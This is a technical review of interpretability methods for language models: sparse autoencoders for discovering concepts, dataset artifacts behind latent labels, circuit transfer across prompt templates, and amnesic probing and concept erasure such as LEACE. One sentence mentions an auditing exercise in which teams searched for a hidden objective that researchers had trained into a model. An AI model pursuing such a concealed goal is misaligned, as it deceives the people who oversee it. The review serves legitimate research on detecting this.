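Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most useful for finding unknown concepts, because they provide a long list of candidates. They argue that the negative results concern known concepts, for which many good methods already exist. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and looks for the concept that answers it. The answer may be a familiar idea such as surprise, but nobody knew in advance to test for it.

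Their main evidence is a method for generating hypotheses about collections of text. It trains an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts, and selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks. A language model then describes each selected latent, and the description becomes a hypothesis. Researchers can check it by labelling the texts for the concept directly, without using the latent, so a latent that misses some cases does less harm than it would in a detector.

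Peng and colleagues report that this SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than four simple alternatives, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The alternatives were selecting embedding dimensions without an SAE, asking a language model for hypotheses, using topic models (which group words that occur together), and using short word sequences. The same five researchers wrote both the method's original paper and the defence of SAEs, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result also concerns the texts rather than a language model, since a hypothesis about headlines can be correct whether or not any language model uses the concept.

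Such comparisons give less support to the case for using SAEs to discover what a network does. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which a latent for "rabbit" was active before a model wrote a line of verse ending in that word. Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. That supports the finding, but it does not show that a simpler search would have missed it. In the dataset examples, Kantamneni and colleagues found the same faults by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe was most active. They suggest that an SAE could still do better when there are several separate cues, because a probe combines them in one direction. Marks mentions an exercise in which teams had to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Semantic search, which finds texts by meaning and needs no access to the model's activations, was a good baseline there.

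## Word cues and other artifacts of the dataset

In AxBench, word counts detected concepts almost as well as a model's activations did, probably in part because a different language model had written the positive examples. The writing style of those examples was an artifact of the dataset. A single word, a position in the prompt or a topic can also be an artifact if it happens to accompany the label.

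The controls described so far mostly miss artifacts, so researchers have to change the data to detect them. Held-out examples from the same dataset contain the same artifact. Random labels break the artifact's link with the label, so a readout that depends on the artifact scores badly on them and looks selective. A trained network can also beat an untrained one because training made the artifact easier to read.

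### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much an interpretation can depend on the corpus. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the final-layer activation at a special token that BERT places at the start. They then read the ten sentences from each corpus that activated a given neuron most strongly.

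On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to questions about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. The top sentences from each dataset suggest a clear label for the neuron, but the labels have nothing in common.

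To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected top-ten lists for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, plus 29 lists of ten random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each list without knowing which kind it was. Both found one in 80% of the neuron lists, 82% of the random-direction lists and 14% of the random-sentence lists. The patterns often changed with the corpus, and neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Since random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, a clear pattern in the top examples is not evidence that a direction is special.

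Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Each corpus occupies its own region, so a linear classifier can tell the corpora apart. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, and these neighbours differ between corpora. Annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

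The study covers whole-sentence activations in one model, and SAE latents, unlike BERT neurons, are inactive on most text. But researchers usually describe latents using the same kind of evidence, the examples from a single corpus that activate them most strongly.

### Latents that seem to detect reasoning

To find latents for a complex behaviour, researchers often compare a corpus that has the behaviour with one that doesn't. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what this method finds. Their reasoning text came from two datasets of worked answers, one on hard mathematics problems and the other on general questions. Their non-reasoning text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. They took 1,000 texts from each source and cut each text to 64 tokens.

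For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in each text and computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two corpora in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

They treated the 100 latents with the largest d as candidate reasoning features. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments, a medium to large difference. But the corpora also differ in topic and style. Worked answers are full of phrases such as "I need to" and "let's break down", which are rare in ordinary web text. The candidates also depended heavily on the choice of reasoning dataset. For the same model and layer, the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents.

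Ma and colleagues then tested whether a few words could activate the candidate latents. For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active and inserted some of them, typically three tokens, into non-reasoning text. They tried eight ways of inserting them, kept the one with the largest effect, and measured that effect with Cohen's d. They call an effect large from 0.8 and small from 0.2. The table shows the percentage of candidates affected in their 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method.

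| Models | Configurations | Large effect | At least a small effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 23–66% | 45–90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 | 4 | 1–8% | 43–56% |
| Gemma 3 4B, with other ranking methods | 2 | 59–65% | 95–96% |

The range of 45 to 90% applies to the 14 main configurations, not to all 22 as the abstract states. It also includes small effects, and at an effect size of d = 0.2 the activations with and without the inserted words still overlap by about 92%. Word cues therefore explain many of the candidates in Gemma 3 but far fewer in Gemma 2. Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts with the originals. Comparing them with texts given unrelated tokens would have shown how much of the effect came from the particular words.

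### Counterexamples and a strict definition

The remaining candidates barely responded to inserted words, so Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples. The model received a latent's top tokens and strongest examples and proposed what the latent detects. It then wrote non-reasoning texts that fit the proposal, and reworded the strongest examples while keeping their reasoning. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it raised the latent above half its maximum on the original examples. A reworded example counted as a false negative if the latent stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds.

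One latent was highly active on worked arithmetic, such as sharing 17 candies between two children. It was also active on bookshelf assembly instructions containing phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". When Gemini rewrote the arithmetic without first-person phrases, the latent was no longer active. Ma and colleagues examined 248 latents this way in their main experiments and more in additional ones, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

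Their strict definition requires a genuine reasoning feature to respond reliably to reasoning and much less to other text, not to respond to reasoning phrases in text without reasoning, and to stay stable when the wording changes. Many useful latents would fail such a test. Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" latent, for example, was not active on the French phrase, so a translation would count against it. Some of the counterexamples are debatable, since working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf arguably takes reasoning. Gemini kept searching until it had several failures, so the results show that failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. Running the same search on latents with an undisputed meaning would show how often a good latent fails.

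There is strong evidence against labelling these individual latents "reasoning", but the models may still represent reasoning internally. Ma and colleagues note that such a representation could be spread over many latents, or that one latent could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect this result. Reasoning texts share a few stock words but vary in content. An SAE can represent a stock word with one latent, but it would need many weakly active latents to represent the varied content, and the sparsity penalty discourages using them.

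Their model of an activation on reasoning text is

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The varied content g is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, with overall strength b. A typical component of the content therefore has a size of only b/√(k − 1). If the dictionary contains exactly these k directions, a penalty of λ reduces the size of every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. The theorem limits how much of the content survives, measured as expected squared length:

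surviving content ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The function φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, so the limit falls extremely fast as k grows.

Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5, and the content spreads over 100 directions. The cue's component shrinks from 1 to 0.75, so 56% of its squared length remains. The content's components have a typical size of 0.1, and only about one in 80 exceeds the cutoff of 0.25. By the theorem, at most 1.4% of the content's squared length remains, and the actual figure is about 0.2%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents.

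This happens even with a perfect dictionary, so it is separate from the problem of an SAE failing to learn the right directions. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that content spreads evenly. If many reasoning texts contained the same kind of step, such as checking an earlier result, that step would be as stable as a cue and could have its own latent. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

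### Circuits and prompt templates

Researchers usually look for a circuit using a dataset built from one or a few prompt templates, so a circuit can also depend on features of the prompts that have nothing to do with the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 32 variants of four common tasks:

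- In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink.
- In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model names the object in one of them.
- In addition, the model gives the sum of two or three numbers.
- In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated pattern of words.

For each variant, they estimated how much every connection affects the answer, averaged these estimates over 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every connection ablated. They then tested circuits across pairs of variants that differ in one respect, running each circuit on the other variant's prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit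 by more than the noise from the choice of test prompts.

| Task | What the variants changed | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Number of people, word order, active or passive, names or letters | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | Number of boxes, position of the relevant box, punctuation, box labels | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | Number of terms, symbols or words | 3 | 2 | 0 |
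| Sequence completion | Length of the pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. With eight boxes, the Qwen circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Others may be small, because the noise threshold for addition was only 1 to 3 percentage points. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

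Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred as the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. When only one circuit transfers, its variant may just require everything the other variant does and more. Replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y" was one of the changes that stopped both circuits from transferring.

Combining the variants in one dataset does not solve the problem, because a circuit can be faithful to the whole dataset while containing two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and looked for a single circuit in Llama. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, although the addition circuit scored only −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit only 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both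 single-task circuits, 70% in only one of them, and 2% in neither. With a cruder method of estimating effects, the mixed circuit scored only 0.08 on entity binding, so mixing two tasks does not always produce a circuit that is faithful to both.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

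### Different circuits with the same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They kept one template and changed only how common its words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. Four sets of prompts used words from different frequency bands, and a control set sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per set, each from newly sampled prompts, for a total of 75.

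The circuits differed considerably in structure. Overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged from 0.37 to 0.76 between different word-frequency bands, depending on the model. It was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher between circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from repeating the extraction, not from word frequency.

To find out whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found in all five sets and added those found in only one. They compared the gain in accuracy on that set with the gain on the others:

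transfer efficiency = average gain on the other sets / gain on the circuit's own set

The ratio would be near 0 if the added connections performed a computation specific to their own set, and near 1 if they helped equally everywhere. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Connections found in at least three of the five sets alone recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. A partial replication on subject–verb agreement gave ratios of 0.94 to 0.99.

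The test can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts whose first token determined the rule. After one token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt; after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule. When they tested a circuit on the other rule, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 57.7%. Choosing randomly between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

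The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Adding a third name or an eighth box can require extra computation, while using a rarer word leaves the copying task the same. The studies also judge transfer differently. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as transfer in one direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. This explanation does not apply to Rai and colleagues' results, because all their circuits contained the same share of connections.

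Extracting more than one circuit for each variant would make Rai and colleagues' results easier to interpret. Their noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred and 0.54 for pairs in which both did, but it is hard to know whether 0.45 is low without the overlap between two circuits for the same variant. Both studies support testing a circuit on each variant separately, because neither its structure nor its average score shows where it works.

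### Checks that separate a property from its cues

The simplest check is to read examples from several corpora, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, and to keep the lists separate. In 62% of their comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations did not overlap. In those cases, a combined top-ten list would have come entirely from one corpus and hidden the disagreement between the two. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) applies a version of this check to neurons that promote a particular next word. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two subsets of the Pile. This is a weak test because two subsets can share the same cue.

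Minimal pairs are texts that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A latent for the word "keys" would also distinguish this pair, so the test needs many nouns, including some like "children" that form the plural without an "s". Changing a suspected cue while keeping the property also helps. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' agreement prompts, the noun nearest the verb always has the opposite number from the subject, so a model that follows the nearest noun is always wrong. But a probe could succeed by predicting the opposite of that noun's number, so a balanced set would also include prompts where both nouns have the same number.

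Paraphrases change the wording, but they are informative only if they keep the property, which people who have not seen the activations could judge. Ma and colleagues' search is a good way to find out how a description fails, but to estimate how often it fails, a researcher should measure the latent on a random sample of paraphrases, including those on which the description still works.

Finally, researchers can look beyond the strongest activations, which often come from unusual text. Among the Quora questions, the 1% farthest from the rest made up 48% of the entries in the neurons' top-ten lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs, against 1.7%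 expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. This is still more than the 0.5% expected if the trends in different corpora were unrelated, so some directions in BERT seem to keep part of their meaning across corpora.

A researcher could sample texts at several levels of an SAE latent's activation, including zero, and check what share of each group fits the latent's label. If the label "reasoning" fits only the texts at the highest level, it describes a small part of what activates the latent. If many texts at zero also contain reasoning, the latent is inactive on much of what its label describes.

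## Information that can be decoded but is not used: amnesic probing and concept erasure

Even if a readout decodes exactly the property it is named after, the network may not use that property. To test whether it does, researchers can train a network on a task where the property cannot help and see whether a probe still finds it. They can also remove the property from a trained network's activations and measure whether its behaviour gets worse.

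### Properties that cannot help with the task

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense is the same in every example, it cannot help a network choose the right answer. They built similar sets in which every subject or every object is singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on ordinary MultiNLI samples of equal size, in which the property varies.

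They then probed all the networks with sentences in which the property varies. The table shows probe accuracy in percent for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would score 50.

| Property | Varies in the training data | Constant in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

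The gap was never larger than 2.6 points across four network designs. The probe could not have achieved its high scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in its training data.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for a network trained on all of MultiNLI. But with random vectors, the probe still did about as well on the network trained only on past-tense sentences as on its counterpart (63.1% against 63.8%).

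The filtering relied on an automatic parser whose labels for tense and number matched the standard ones in only 88 to 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "constant" set. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task in which a network decides whether two strings of the letters a and b begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place in a random half of the strings, so it carried no information about the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Networks with smaller activations retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that a network keeps it partly because it has spare capacity.

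### Removing a property step by step

This design requires training new networks, so it cannot show what an existing model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead edited BERT's activations. They reasoned that if BERT uses a property to predict words, it should predict them less well without it. For the removal they used iterative null-space projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). The whole procedure has four steps:

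1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project each activation onto the classifier's null space, which contains the vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again. Stop when a new classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common class.
4. Feed the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how often it predicts the right word.

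If the classifier has a single weight vector w of length one, each projection is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the score w · h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2w, or (1.2, 1.6), and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The projection gives every activation a score of zero, so this classifier gives the same answer for all of them.

A different classifier may still succeed, so the method repeats the projection. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate without loss.

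Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained on formal tasks. In a transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, removing the probe's direction eliminated close to a third of the model's accuracy, yet a refitted probe still decoded the depth perfectly. The drop therefore does not show how the network would perform without the information. A small drop can also mislead. In a pretrained Mamba model, which updates a running state instead of using attention, removing one direction eliminated only 0.02% of its accuracy on another task, but removing directions until no linear probe worked eliminated almost all of it. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced the pretrained models' accuracy only slightly.

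Amnesic probing that removes only one direction remains common, and the review by Barez and colleagues describes the method this way. Refitting a probe after the edit takes little effort and shows whether the information is still there. The same check applies when a researcher ablates a single SAE latent.

### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's final layer, just before it predicts a word. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any edit. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

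| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal | Words right with label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
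| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced it from 94.1% to 61.9%.

Removing any directions can damage an activation, so as a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. For coarse parts of speech, this left accuracy at 89.7%, so most of the damage came from which directions they removed, not how many. The control is much less informative for grammatical relations, because BERT could hardly predict anything after they removed 738 random directions out of 768.

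The other control restores the true label. Elazar and colleagues attached to each edited activation a short vector that encodes the property's correct value, then trained the output layer to use it. They call this a test of selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's. If BERT had lost only the property, accuracy should recover. The extra label and training also improve predictions from unedited activations by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery would mean about 97 or 98%. Accuracy reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the edit had evidently removed other information as well. Accuracy for fine-grained parts of speech also fell short of full recovery.

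Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (rank correlation about 0.09, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to establish this, since even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant. Raw accuracy also depends on how common the largest class is. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, 93.5%, but always guessing the most common class scores 86.1%. If the properties are ranked by the probe's margin over that guess, the correlation with the drop in word prediction is about 0.77. That figure is also hard to interpret, because the erasure removed more directions for properties with more classes. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a decodable property can be unimportant.

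The changes in BERT's predictions support the claim about parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training. Removing information about coarse parts of speech then cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions cut it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. After the edit, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final" in some sentences. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times afterwards. We would expect such errors if the edit removed information about parts of speech, but not if it only did general damage.

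### What a zero drop leaves open

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's final layer. When the target word was hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points more than removing random directions did. Edits to earlier layers suggested that BERT uses this information mainly in its middle layers. What remains in the final layer may be left over from a step that is already complete.

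Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. An edit at one early layer therefore does not show how the model would behave without that information.

A property can also take part in the computation without being necessary. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied transformers that process nested brackets. A probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Other interventions indicated that the same directions still help determine where the second layer attends. That attention goes almost entirely to the most recent unclosed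 bracket, and blocking this connection hurt performance.

### Erasing with fewer directions

Iterative projection removed 264 directions to erase a property with only 12 classes. Each classifier's direction is useful for telling the classes apart, but removing it does not usually remove the whole difference between them. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection, which takes its directions from class averages and needs no classifier:

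wᵢ = mean activation of class i − mean activation of all other classes

It then projects these directions out at once, so it removes at most one direction per class. In Jiang's example, the class means are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so their difference is (1, 1). Projecting this out turns every activation into (0, 0), which erases both copies of the property in one step. For a yes-or-no property, the removed direction is the one difference-in-means uses for detection and steering.

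Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. If every class has the same mean activation, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, and the converse also holds. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score at the class mean. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score. If all classes have the same mean, this lower bound is the loss of a constant guess, so no choice of weights can do better.

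Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one among linear maps with an added constant that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the directions that correlate with the labels, and reverses the rescaling. With two classes, this simplifies to

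x′ = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

Here δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix gives mean projection, apart from a constant shift.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates with mean zero, variances 2 and 1, and covariance 1, and that the class means differ only in the first coordinate. Mean projection sets that coordinate to zero, turning (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second coordinate, which gives (x₂, x₂). Both methods make the class means equal, but the mean squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

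The erasure method can change which layer seems important. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time. After 20 rounds, iterative projection had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Word prediction suffered most at layer 6 when they used iterative projection and at layer 11 when they used LEACE. Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 when the target word was visible. They used iterative projection, but subtracted the effect of removing random directions.

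Because LEACE makes small edits, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer in turn, which makes it harder for later layers to rebuild the erased property. They measured how many bits the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model needed to encode each byte of text. Erasing part-of-speech information raised this number from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions did not change it. An earlier erasure method raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

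Even LEACE probably did additional damage to the Pythia models. Three of the four needed 2.79 to 3.57 bits per byte, but predicting each token from its overall frequency, without context, requires only 2.66. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should do at least that well.

### The BERT experiment with better tools

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for the three properties whose original data were available. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent, with accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in parentheses. Accuracy without any edit was 94.1%.

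| Property removed | Iterative projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |

Iterative projection failed the random-direction control for fine parts of speech and grammatical relations, where random directions did more damage than the chosen ones. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true labels, accuracy recovered to about 97% after either of these two methods. After iterative projection, it reached 87% for grammatical relations and 92% for fine parts of speech.

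For fine parts of speech, the original study had passed the control. The model's word-prediction accuracy was 12.3% after the part-of-speech directions were removed and 56.5% after the same number of random directions were removed. The original study removed 585 directions, while the rerun had to remove 765 of 768 before the classifiers failed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. After 765 random directions were removed, the model could no longer predict words in the control either, so whether the result passed depended on how many rounds the classifiers happened to need.

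The control may also have removed too much from the activations. In the version with hidden target words, removing 738 directions for grammatical relations reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent dimensions) by only 425, so those directions seem to have overlapped. 738 random directions would almost certainly be independent. The randomly edited activations were also less similar to the originals, with an average cosine of 0.19, compared with 0.50 after iterative projection. A fairer control would match the drop in rank instead of the number of directions. This change would hardly matter for mean projection and LEACE, which remove few directions.

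The corrected figures support the original claim that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original study and by 4 points with LEACE. The results come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that repeated runs gave similar results. They did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries.

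### Correlated properties

An edit can pass both controls and still remove the wrong property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) considers a network that predicts a person's profession, with profession in one coordinate and gender in another. If the two are correlated in the data, a gender probe may use both coordinates. It may do so even if the gender coordinate alone gives perfect accuracy, because also using profession can increase the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

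Suppose that in the earlier example the first coordinate is profession, the second is gender, and the gender probe has the slanted direction w = (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession but different genders have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projecting out w turns these into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate now gives the two people different professions. Its answer depends on gender, which it did not before the edit. A researcher who saw its accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender.

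Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use a given concept. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Its training examples all had the same value for the concept, so it had no reason to rely on negation. The researchers then ran iterative projection with data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees. The classifier ended up guessing at random whenever the two were correlated, but not when they were uncorrelated, so the number of projections alone cannot explain the failure.

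Elazar and colleagues' two controls would not reliably detect this mistake. Removing random directions does little harm because they rarely coincide with the one that encodes profession. Restoring the gender label can recover some accuracy simply because gender helps predict profession in such data.

LEACE can also alter properties that correlate with the one it erases. If profession correlates with gender in the data, the mean representations of men and women also differ in the profession coordinate, so making the means equal has to change that coordinate. Researchers can reduce this risk by fitting the edit to data in which the two properties are independent. Kumar and colleagues also recommend applying any removal method to a classifier known not to use the concept, as a null model for the removal.

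### Information that survives erasure

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but a network's later layers are not linear. Suppose one class has activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. The product of the two coordinates still identifies the class, since it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) contains a similar example, with two points in each group that a curved boundary separates after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can remove all nonlinear information without destroying much else, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

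The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) fitted the edit, trained the probe and tested it on three separate sets of examples. LEACE removed gender and profession from BERT's activations almost completely, but on a speech model, some information could still be decoded from new data. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' results, a probe also identified grammatical relations with 14.3% accuracy after LEACE, slightly above the 11.4% from always guessing the most common class.

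LEACE can also leave a concept decodable to a reader of the activations who already knows something else about the example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE equalises the class means over the whole dataset, not within each value of another label, such as profession. Men might score higher than women on some direction among nurses and lower among surgeons. If the two differences cancel out overall, LEACE leaves both in place. Anyone who knows the profession can then use them to infer gender, and a network that has computed the profession could do the same.

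Naowarat and colleagues also found that a property can be decoded from more than one set of directions. The directions used by an ordinary probe for gender in BERT contained all the linearly decodable information about gender, but much of that information was also available outside them. LEACE found different directions that contained it equally well and left almost none outside. The network may therefore use the information from directions other than the probe's.

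### Completeness and selectivity

A good intervention should change the target property completely and leave the others unchanged. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured these two aims as completeness and selectivity in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They trained separate validation probes on data that the interventions had not used, selected so that its properties were independent.

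For removal, the ideal is that the validation probe gives all k values of the property equal probability. Let TV be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Then

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · TV(probe's output after the edit, equal probabilities)

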